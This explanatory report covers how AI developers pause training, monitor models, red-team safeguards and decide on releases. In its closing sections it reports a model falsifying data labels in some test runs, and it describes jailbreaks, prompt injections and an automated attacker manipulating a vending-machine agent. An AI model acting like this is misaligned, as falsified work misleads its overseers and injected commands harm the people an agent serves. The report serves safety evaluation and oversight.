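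Forecasts offer another check. Belfield proposes that before a large run, companies tell the public or their governments how much computation they will use, how capable they expect the model to be, whether it will approach a risk threshold, and how they will monitor it during training. If the model then did much better than forecast, the developer would have a reason to test early. Anthropic promised to make internal forecasts before each run but explicitly said they were not binding.

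In August 2026, OpenAI added a requirement for continuous monitoring during all reinforcement learning that involves tools on its more capable models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes automated detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it generates, and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators. The company estimated that monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of that used to run the monitored models. Such a system can detect an attempted break-out within minutes, when the next scheduled test might be months away. But because it detects only what a model does, it would probably miss an ability that the model never had occasion to use, so periodic tests are still necessary.

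### From a warning sign to a decision

Anthropic's 2023 policy set out in advance what would happen when a test gave a warning:

1. If the containment measures for the next safety level were ready, Anthropic would make sure they were active and continue training.
2. If they were not ready, it would pause training and investigate whether the model was really close to the next level or the test was too sensitive.
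3. If the test was too sensitive, it would design a new one and amend the policy before continuing.
4. If the model was close, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next level and put its containment measures in place.
5. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights immediately, and senior staff including the chief executive would decide whether to delete them.

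A company under commercial pressure would find it easiest to excuse itself at the third step, because almost any alarming test can seem too sensitive to people who want to continue. Anthropic limited this risk by requiring a formal amendment to the policy, so a research team could not replace the test and continue without the board's approval.

By 2025 Anthropic had shifted the burden of proof. It had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, rather than wait for a test to give a warning. If it could not show this, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. An ambiguous result therefore counts against the developer, which gives it a reason to build better tests.

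The 2025 version also added options between continuing and stopping. If the full security standard was not ready, Anthropic could use a temporary substitute that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If no substitute would do, it would delete the weights. Until the standard was in place, it would not train any other model with as much effective compute or more. It did not have to finish the safeguards for public release before resuming training, because those apply to customer use and a model in training has no customers. Anthropic replaced these rules in February 2026 with its much narrower promise to delay.

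### OpenAI's rule for Critical models

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires tests of every frontier model before release. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before then, the company also tests it during development, at a point it considers suitable rather than at a fixed interval like Anthropic's. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, decides when to order deeper tests.

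During development, OpenAI requires appropriate security controls for a model with High capability and further safeguards for one with Critical capability, whether or not it plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help. OpenAI lists its own infrastructure among the possible targets, so withholding such a model from the public would not make it safe.

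When OpenAI wrote the rule, it had no Critical models and no agreed standard for protecting one, so for all three of its risk areas it promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Specifying them would be enough to lift the halt under this rule alone, but not under the whole framework, which also requires safeguards to sufficiently minimise the risk during development.

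OpenAI seems to have read the rule as requiring adequate protection more than a complete stop. When it concluded in August 2026 that Astra might be Critical, it let Astra training and evaluations continue where they met its new security requirements and kept many others paused. This reading is defensible, since a halt is meant to prevent unprotected work on the model. But it makes the rule less automatic than the word "halt" suggests, because OpenAI decides which work is protected well enough.

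### What a pause can stop

Companies and journalists use "pause" for several different measures. The most complete is to stop a model's training run. The model then gets no more capable through training, and the developer can save its progress and continue later. But the existing weights remain worth stealing, so a company that stops training without improving its security has done little to prevent theft. The developer also loses time, and its chips sit idle or move to less valuable work.

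A developer can instead stop one kind of training. In August 2026 OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and continued with smaller experiments. During reinforcement learning a model practises tasks, often by running code, so stopping it removes many opportunities for an accident and slows the growth of the model's skills. If pretraining continues during the pause, the next round of reinforcement learning may begin with a stronger model, and the developer will need better safeguards than the ones it paused to build.

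Stopping internal use acts fastest against accidents and misuse by staff. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each job before letting it resume. Stopping internal use also interrupts safety research and much reinforcement learning, because both require running the model. OpenAI tried to limit the disruption to safety research by moving safety and alignment work to its more secure environments first.

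The fourth option is to wait before starting the next run, as Anthropic did in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. During the delay, nobody can steal or misuse the more dangerous model because it does not exist yet, but waiting does not reduce the risk from models the company already has. It also helps only if the developer can fix the problem in the time available. Six weeks may be enough to close a known security gap, but *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk of superintelligent AI very small would take many years.

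A delayed start is also hard for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Tech Trenches also doubts a related experiment, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety.

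### Carrying out a pause and ending it

A decision to pause a model is not much use if staff cannot find every running copy. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, the central system OpenAI has built for this. Each research job has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before it produces output. If someone halts the job, Control Room refuses permission and output stops within 35 seconds. A monitoring model can also trigger a halt. If Control Room fails during frontier research, it blocks all requests until it is working again, so an attacker could not keep a model running by disabling it.

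Deciding to resume is harder, because the developer needs evidence that something has changed. In August OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to check its models' behaviour and its safeguards. This is sensible, but it assumes that a small run predicts how a large one will behave, which would not hold if capability jumped suddenly.

Under the safety case guidelines that OpenAI published in September, the written argument for a training run should cover how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another team member then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the people running the training must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and any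 one of them can veto the run. If someone later discovers a security flaw that undermines the argument, OpenAI plans to immediately pause every affected run.

These guidelines require the developer to argue that it is safe to continue training, whereas a scheduled test allows training to continue until someone finds a problem. OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they apply only to reinforcement learning. They do not cover use of a finished model by OpenAI's staff or the public.

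## Testing safeguards and deciding whether to release

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes two ways a developer can justify releasing a finished model. The developer can use capability tests to argue that the model is too weak to help anyone do serious harm. Or it can accept that the model would be dangerous without safeguards and argue that they make misuse unlikely enough. To make the second argument, the developer has to red-team its safeguards. Skilled testers usually find some way through, so the developer needs to know how long that took, how useful the answers were, and how many real attackers would go to the same trouble.

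### Setting the requirement before the test

In February 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems*. As summarised in UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the method has five steps for the developer:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, and against whom.
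2. Describe the safeguards planned for the deployed system.
3. Gather evidence of how well they work, for example by red-teaming them.
4. Plan how to reassess them regularly after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

In the first step, the developer turns its usage policy into requirements that a red team can test. A policy might say that users are not allowed to carry out cyberattacks with the model, but that is a rule for users, and no test of the model could prove it false. UK AISI would have the developer require instead that its safeguards prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks, because a red team can show that this requirement isn't met. It also recommends specifying which attackers the safeguards must stop. A filter that stops a curious amateur who spends an afternoon trying to get past it may do little against a well-funded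 criminal group, so the same red-team result could be a pass or a fail depending on which attackers the developer promised to stop.

In the second step, UK AISI distinguishes safeguards that block harmful behaviour, such as filters, from those that keep attackers out of the system, such as identity checks. A third category, maintenance, covers whatever keeps the other safeguards working as attackers adapt. The method does not cover protection against theft of the model.

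UK AISI recommends that outsiders either gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. It also sees value in showing them the final justification and publishing a redacted version. But it lets the developer set the requirement, usually from the company's own safety framework. A company with a weak requirement could therefore follow all five steps and still release a dangerous model. If the company published the requirement, readers could at least see that it was weak.

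### Measuring an attacker's effort

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked at UK AISI, apply these steps to a hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The attacker they consider is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

Specialists in the threat first write a set of requests that represent the help an attacker would need. Red-teamers then try to get answers from a system with safeguards like those planned for release. They may word the requests however they like, start with the easiest, and use anything a real attacker could, including jailbreaks that other people have posted or offered for sale. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Grading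 on a scale matters because a jailbreak can make the model's answers worse, and a vague or mistaken answer is a much less serious failure than a fully useful one. The result is a curve for each tester showing requests fulfilled against hours spent evading the safeguards.

A red team that doesn't try hard can make a weak safeguard look good, so the hypothetical developer hires contractors with a record of getting past safeguards. It pays them a bonus when they succeed and drops those who do much worse than the rest. None of them may own shares in the company, because a shareholder gains when the model passes. Members of the public can also take part through a bug bounty, which pays only those who get past the safeguards.

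Some safeguards, such as account bans, need to be tested separately. If the developer kept banning testers' accounts, the testers would spend their time opening new ones instead of looking for flaws. Clymer and colleagues let testers continue when they would have been banned. Another red team measures how long a banned attacker would need to regain access, and Clymer and colleagues add this to the testers' recorded time.

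A test can overstate what a real attacker could do if the developer doesn't patch flaws while it runs. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any question, could fulfil every request in one sitting. A real attacker who can use only about three answers a day would still be working when the developer fixed the flaw. The developer therefore patches during the test every 24 hours or after three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first.

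### From effort to expected harm

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a developer could use red-teaming results to decide whether to release a model. Suppose that 1,000 people a year would like to misuse the model to cause serious harm. Based on how much effort red-teamers needed to get useful help from it, experts estimate that 2 per cent of these people, or 20, would persist long enough to do the same. The help raises each of the 20 people's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, so the model adds 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 expected incidents a year, or one every 50 years. If the developer had set a limit of 0.05 expected incidents a year in advance, it could release the model.

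The margin is smaller than it looks, because the estimate would reach the limit if 5 per cent of the people persisted instead of 2. Nobody has good data on how long would-be mass murderers keep trying, and red-team results also have statistical limitations.

Clymer and colleagues replace the single percentage with two curves. One, f(t), describes how attackers are spread by the time *t* they would invest before giving up. The other, p(t), gives the chance that someone who invests that much time succeeds. With *a* attempts a year and average damage *D* from a success, the yearly risk is

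R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

For each length of time, the developer multiplies the share of attackers who would spend that long trying by their chance of success, then adds up the results. It does this for a world without the assistant and again for one with the safeguarded assistant. The difference between the two totals is the risk the assistant adds, which the developer compares with its limit.

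The red-team results affect the risk estimate through p(t). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a novice needs 60 answers and can use three a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If red-teaming suggests that evading the safeguards for 60 requests takes another 40 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 60 as they would otherwise have had on day 20. If most novices would give up before day 60, the safeguards remove most of the added risk, even though anyone patient enough can eventually evade them.

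A marginal-risk limit counts only the risk an assistant adds, which shrinks towards zero if the baseline includes a rival's equally capable model without safeguards. Anthropic avoided this problem in 2025 by measuring harm against the tools attackers had in 2023.

Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters but think it is generally more helpful than no model. They warn that making every assumption cautious would not solve the problem, because the developer would then raise false alarms and take on unnecessary costs. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* defends the approach by arguing that thresholds on measured effectiveness allow transparent release decisions. That seems right even if the estimates are poor. For example, a critic who thinks that 6 per cent of attackers would persist can point out that the added risk in the first example should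 be 0.06, which is over the limit. The critic would have much less to dispute if the developer had promised only "strong safeguards".

### Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment standard

Anthropic decided against a number. In Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company considered it infeasible to estimate the risk of catastrophic misuse with confidence. It had to show instead that a model met the ASL-3 deployment standard, which it first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and has since replaced. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic set seven requirements:

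- **Threat modelling:** make a compelling case that it has mapped the ways an attacker could catastrophically misuse the system.
- **Defence in depth:** build several layers, so that one can catch what another misses.
- **Red-teaming:** show by attacking the system that realistic attackers are very unlikely to get dangerous help consistently.
- **Rapid remediation:** find and fix breaches before they meaningfully increase an attacker's ability to do catastrophic harm.
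- **Monitoring:** specify in advance what evidence would show that risk is still in the accepted range, and review it regularly.
- **Trusted users:** set criteria for giving vetted users a version with fewer safeguards, and protect that version in other ways.
- **Third-party environments:** document how the model will meet the same criteria on a partner's platform.

The red-teaming requirement covered every generally accessible system. Anthropic had to demonstrate that attackers with realistic access and resources were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that made them much more able to cause catastrophic harm than they would be with other available tools. This was looser than the 2023 version, because "consistently" allows attackers an occasional success. Anthropic also no longer specified how many hours of expert work it expected, and it set no level of access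 or pass mark.

Its reason was that a sensible pass mark depends on how well the company monitors the system and how quickly it can fix a jailbreak. This is fair, since a flaw that lasts an hour is less dangerous than one that lasts a month. But the approach also meant that Anthropic would decide what counted as passing at about the same time as it decided whether to release the model.

In its safeguards report, Anthropic took the standard to mean that it must put "significant obstacles" in the way of the most likely routes to harm. It assumed that someone making a weapon would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, so it focused on universal jailbreaks that leave the model's answers detailed and accurate. When Anthropic wrote the commitment, almost anyone could easily find and use such jailbreaks.

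The main evidence came from a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Anthropic estimated that these four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. This is good evidence that sustained help had become hard to get. It is weaker evidence about the released system, because the challenge tested earlier filters. The released filters were smaller, and Anthropic had set a lower target for how often they blocked harmless requests by mistake. Anthropic partly addressed this by testing the release version on earlier successful attacks, though this covered only attacks it already knew about. The new version blocked 98.3 per cent of them, compared with 93.1 per cent for an older version that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming.

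Anthropic also found that jailbroken answers were worse. Averaged over the eight questions, they contained about 70 per cent as many of the graded details as answers from an unprotected model, although they scored higher on one question. Part of the average gap probably arose because participants, as Anthropic acknowledges, moved to the next question as soon as they reached a passing score, whereas someone building a weapon would keep asking.

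If Anthropic could not show that a model met the standard, it might still be able to offer the model by using temporary substitutes, as with its security standard. These could include blocking some answers, passing questions on a dangerous topic to a weaker model, or making the automated monitoring more sensitive. If several measures were safe enough, Anthropic would choose the one that changed least for customers. If none was, it would withdraw the model and offer a less capable one until the safeguards were ready.

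A successful red-team attack can also lead to a redesign. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers found a universal jailbreak that the company's standard detection methods missed. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the American counterpart of UK AISI. Anthropic restructured its safeguards rather than just patching that jailbreak.

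### Why the condition must outlast the release

In the first invented example, the developer released its model with an expected 0.02 incidents a year. Suppose that six months later somebody publishes a new attack that needs far less time and skill. Now 20 per cent of the 1,000 would-be misusers are willing to make the effort. The model itself is the same, but the expected number of incidents has risen tenfold, to four times the limit:

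| Situation (invented numbers) | Would-be misusers with access | Share willing to make the effort | Added chance of harm, each | Expected incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 1,000 | 2% | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| After the new attack | 1,000 | 20% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| After narrowing access | 200 | 20% | 0.1% | 0.04 |

To get back under 0.05, the developer must either fix the flaw or narrow access. In the last row, it has added identity checks that keep out four fifths of the would-be misusers. If its commitment had applied only on release day, it could have left the model open to everyone at 0.2 without violating that commitment.

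Such a change is likely because far more people attack a model once it is public than during testing, and they share what they find. UK AISI lists the discovery of new ways around safeguards as one reason to retest a model already in use.

How fast the developer reacts also matters. If it needs one month to restore the original level of protection, the expected total for the year is about 0.035 (one month at the higher rate and eleven at the lower). If it needs three months, the expected total is 0.065, which exceeds the model's limit for the year despite the repair.

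Clymer and colleagues' safety case includes three rules. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the limit. It keeps the red team working throughout deployment, with months to search for attacks and money to buy them on black markets. If the estimate is on course to exceed the limit, the developer strengthens the safeguards within a month or restricts access.

Clymer and colleagues chose a month arbitrarily but tested it by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats the safeguards. Risk took three months to exceed the limit, because attackers still needed time to do the rest of the work. That result depends on the threat, and a month would be far too long if a novice could do serious damage within days. They leave such fast threats as an open problem, and also find this kind of argument hard to make when a few answers are enough to cause harm.

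Anthropic's arrangements in 2025 were similar. If Anthropic learned of a change that could seriously weaken its argument for the safeguards, the Responsible Scaling Officer had 30 days to investigate and take corrective action. The company also had to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year. To hear of new attacks early, it hired firms to watch public forums and black markets, and it paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, which is at most $520 an hour for 50 hours' work.

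Anthropic could develop fixes quickly. In one experiment, it took attacks from the first half of a red-teaming exercise, had language models write variations on them, and trained a filter on the results. The success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Building the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, although putting a filter into service could take days. The new filter also blocked more harmless but difficult biology questions, with the share rising from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent.

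Even with these measures, Anthropic did not expect to prevent all jailbreaks. It predicted that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less. At the upper end, that is 73 days a year. The gaps between jailbreaks would seriously hinder an attacker who needs steady advice for months, but one who could get a usable plan in a single day would only have to wait until a jailbreak was available. The case for the safeguards depends heavily on Anthropic's judgement that the second kind of attack is less likely. Anthropic admitted that it was unsure about this, and provisionally left short interactions out of its main analysis.

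### Releasing in stages

A developer can also start with narrow access and widen it as evidence comes in. It might release the model first to a few vetted organisations, then to customers who have proved their identity, and finally to the public. Each stage changes who can attack the system, so each needs its own risk estimate and release decision. In the invented example, if only five of the 1,000 would-be misusers could get into a programme for vetted laboratories, the expected number of incidents would be no more than 0.005 a year, even if all five were willing to make the effort. A model too dangerous for the public could therefore be acceptable for release to those laboratories, perhaps with fewer filters.

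Anthropic allowed for this in its ASL-3 safeguards. Some customers with a legitimate need could use models without the real-time filters after staff checked each organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security. An attacker might still deceive the staff or steal a customer's login details, so Anthropic continued to monitor these accounts.

One model may therefore have several levels of protection at once. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research group GovAI, recommends that developers evaluate the safeguards for each major form of access instead of once per model, and that they publish how often the safeguards block harmless requests. Without that figure, readers could not tell whether a model got an excellent red-team result simply by refusing to discuss biology at all.

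Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would take the choice of release stage away from developers. They propose three tiers of access, run by regulators or national AI institutes. Anyone could download deliberately limited models for learning. Researchers and businesses could use stronger ones under conditions that tighten as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and the operator would record what they did. This would make access easier to trace, but officials would also decide who counts as a legitimate user, and independent researchers might find it hard to qualify.

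If a developer first releases a model only to vetted customers, an absence of reported jailbreaks is weak evidence that the safeguards will hold in a wider release. These customers have little reason to attack the model and could lose a valuable account if they did, so a developer could hear of no jailbreaks for months and still see one within hours of public release. During the limited release, the developer needs to pay red-teamers to test the version it plans to make public.

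### When the weights are public

None of the remedies described so far works once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer can't ban users, update filters on other people's computers or take the model back. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computation. Once one person has done this and shared the altered copy, others can download it without any skill.

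In the invented example, the effort needed to evade the safeguards would fall to almost nothing. In the worst case, all 1,000 would-be misusers would then get the model's help. The expected number of incidents would be 1 a year, 20 times the limit, and the developer could no longer reduce it by narrowing access.

Testers therefore have to assume that users will remove the model's safeguards, so they learn very little about the risk from testing its refusals. It is more useful to test what the model can do after the testers have stripped its protections and trained it further, as an attacker would. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic repeated its earlier warning that open-weight models might be unable to pass its red-teaming. Toh and Jain add that a test covers only the version tested, whereas users will retrain the model, merge it with others and connect it to new tools. The developer cannot withdraw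 the model once users have improved it, so the developer needs a larger margin below the threshold than for a hosted service.

Open release can still be acceptable for some models. Toh and Jain list benefits such as private use, independent auditing and less dependence on a few companies, and would restrict only the most capable systems. But for a model near a dangerous threshold, the developer's main alternative to withholding the weights is to make the model less dangerous before publishing them.

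### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, tried this in October 2026. Its previous model, Kimi K3, had gone online on 16 July, eleven days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights, and UK AISI and CAISI tested it in the interval. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

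They also found that K3 was well behind the strongest models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 flaws on average. Because anyone would soon be able to download and modify K3, these capability results were a much better guide to the risk of release than the missing safeguards. The missing safeguards would have been the urgent finding for a hosted service, because the developer could have added some.

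K3.1 Pro is a version of K3 with substantially more post-training. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it was available online immediately, and the weights were due by 4 November. Moonshot had found hacking material in the data for an intermediate stage of training and in the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed this material but kept the general coding tasks, as reported in The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

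Moonshot then measured the precautions' effect with an internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent, and a similar version trained without the precautions scored 90.5 per cent, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (The Indian Express). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that K3 had scored 33 per cent.

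The removal roughly doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But its score was still 48 points higher than K3's. Without the precautions it would have been 57.5 points higher, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the gain. General programming skill probably accounts for much of the remaining gain, since a model that understands code well can often work out how to break it. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues had already called it an open question whether removing training data works, because dangerous knowledge often has harmless uses too.

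Removing data does have one advantage over adding a filter, because an attacker can delete a filter but has to teach a model what it never learned. The two scores don't show how hard that teaching would be. A more demanding release test would measure how close red-teamers could bring the model's score to 90.5 per cent if they had the weights, a realistic budget and a collection of hacking material.

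Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a weak kind of conditional commitment. The frontier moves, so a model that would have broken the rule in July might satisfy it by October. The aim also doesn't account for the protections around other companies' models. If the strongest hacking models are available only as monitored services, releasing the weights of an equally capable model wouldn't extend the frontier, but it would give that ability to everyone those services would turn away. Finally, the aim doesn't specify a test score above which Moonshot would keep the weights private.

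The twelve days between the launch and the promised release of the weights were Moonshot's last opportunity to act on a bad result. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights were available. By then, it would be too late to withdraw the model.

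## How much a red-team result can prove

One successful attack proves that a model's safeguards can be bypassed. If a tester gets usable instructions for a nerve agent out of the model, the safeguards have a flaw, even if many other testers missed it. A failed attack proves much less, because there may be a flaw somewhere the tester didn't look.

There is usually some way past a frontier model's safeguards, so a red team that finds none has probably learned more about its own limits than about the model's. UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

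A successful red-team attack does not show how often the attack would work for other people. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe red-teaming as valuable for "existence proofs of dangerous capabilities". They argue that it is not, by itself, a stable basis for judging whether a model systematically helps non-experts.

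### What a run of failures rules out

Statisticians have a rule of thumb for experiments in which something never happens. Assume that every attack has the same chance p of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all n attempts fail is then (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with n failures is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

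If all n attempts fail, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

If 300 attempts all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 1 per cent. If people attack the model 100,000 times after its public release, a 1 per cent success rate would mean 1,000 successes. To lower the bound to one expected success in 100,000 attempts, testers would need 300,000 failures in a row.

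Tests of this size can miss rare failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research, a firm that looks for deception in AI models. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. A team that stopped after 300 runs would have had a 60 per cent chance of seeing no false labels.

A more serious problem is that the bound applies only to the conditions tested. In the same test, Apollo also ran the task 20,000 times with prompts explaining the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra produced no false labels. By the rule, its rate under those prompts was below 0.015 per cent. Under the ordinary prompts it was 0.17 per cent, at least eleven times as high. Anyone who had used only the prompts that explained the harm would have underestimated how often Astra produced false labels under ordinary ones.

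Red-team attempts aren't independent. Three hundred small variations on one known jailbreak are closer to one independent attempt than to 300. Outside the test, attackers copy whatever works, so one person's success makes everyone who hears about it more likely to succeed.

An average success rate can hide large differences between scenarios. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated red-teaming tools, tested Astra on 1,810 prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page. OpenAI reports an 8.5 per cent chance, averaged across scenarios, that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. If every scenario were equally weak and the attempts were independent, each attempt would succeed about 0.6 per cent of the time, and an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 45 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If attacks always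 succeeded in a few scenarios and never in the rest, the average would still be 8.5 per cent after 100 attempts. The published average is consistent with both cases, which call for different repairs.

### From a test result to a decision

A developer has to decide what to do without knowing the true rate, and how far a result should move it depends on what it believed beforehand. Take 100 new models, with invented numbers throughout. Twenty are dangerous and 80 are safe. A test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones:

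| | Dangerous | Safe | Total | Chance that a model in this row is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the test | 16 | 8 | 24 | 67% |
| Passes the test | 4 | 72 | 76 | 5% |

A pass lowers the chance of danger from 20 per cent to about 5, and a failure raises it to about 67. Neither settles the matter, so the right response depends on what each mistake costs. Say that delaying a model costs $100 million and fully fixes the danger, if there is one. The total cost for all 100 models then depends on how much harm each dangerous model does on average after release:

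| Policy | Harm of $100 million | Harm of $1 billion | Harm of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release every model | $2 billion | $20 billion | $200 billion |
| Delay every model | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Delay only those that fail | $2.8 billion | $6.4 billion | $42.4 billion |

Following the test is the cheapest policy only in the middle column. In the left column, the harm is no bigger than the cost of a delay, so no delay is worthwhile. In the right column, the four dangerous models that pass do $40 billion of damage, and the developer would do better to delay every model than to trust the test. The test is useful when the harm is between about $150 million and $1.9 billion. Above that range, a 5 per cent chance of danger is still too high, and the developer needs a better test or safeguards that it applies whatever the result.

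The harm in each column is an average, so it can reflect a small chance of a much greater harm. Anthropic's first policy dealt with events that might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a dangerous model had a 1 in 200 chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe, the expected harm would be $1 billion, and the middle column would apply. If the chance were 1 in 20, the expected harm would be $10 billion, and the right-hand column would apply.

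Eight of the 24 delays are false alarms, which waste $800 million and keep useful models from customers. They also reduce trust in the test. Staff who have seen a third of the alarms turn out to be mistaken will want a more lenient threshold, and then more of the dangerous models will pass.

If a second test were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, the chance that a model passing both was dangerous would fall from about 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. If both tests missed the same dangerous models, the developer would feel more confident, but the chance would still be about 5 per cent.

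The result in this example depends heavily on how many dangerous models the test misses. If the test caught only 40 per cent of them, 12 would pass along with the 72 safe ones, and a model that passed would have a 14 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the harm from a dangerous model were $1 billion, the developer should then delay even the models that pass. Real tests probably miss more than their designers hope, for several reasons.

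### Stronger attackers find more

Testers may not be good enough at attacking. In *GPT‑Red* (July 2026), OpenAI compared human red-teamers with GPT-Red, a model trained specifically to attack other models. Both proposed prompt injections against GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios. The humans succeeded in 13 per cent of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84 per cent. The human testers therefore missed a weakness in at least 71 per cent of the scenarios.

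OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, rewarding it for causing failures and rewarding a varied group of defending models for resisting the attacks and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. The training used computing power on the scale of some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. It helped, since GPT-Red also beat an ordinary GPT-5.5 that was only prompted to attack, across a set of ten data-theft scenarios.

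The attacks also worked outside the laboratory. An AI agent runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, much like Anthropic's shop. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

Automated attackers are well suited to prompt injection because software can check whether an attack worked, such as whether a price changed. Judging whether an answer would help someone make a pathogen takes a specialist, so automated attackers may have a smaller advantage over humans there.

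The same attacker also becomes a worse measure of a model's resistance once developers train on its attacks. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which then failed on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Sol became more resistant to GPT-Red, but its resistance to other attackers may have improved less. The figures for the next model, Astra, suggest a similar difference. On OpenAI's GPT-Red tests of indirect prompt injection, the failure rate fell from 3.77 per cent for Sol to 0.21 per cent for Astra, a factor of 18. The success rate of Gray Swan's attacks fell from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent, a factor of about three. Gray Swan's figures cover 15 attempts, which narrows the gap between the models, but converting them to single attempts (assuming independence) raises the factor only to about 3.5.

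OpenAI partly guards against this in its jailbreak tests by taking half of the prompts from an attacker model that it did not use to generate training data. A release condition should probably rely on attackers like that one and on outsiders.

### Time, and a different set of ideas

Even a skilled red team can miss a vulnerability if it has too little time. UK AISI's testers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. A red team with only one hour would have broken the older model and passed the newer one, although both had a universal jailbreak.

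Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment, partly because the testing period was so short.

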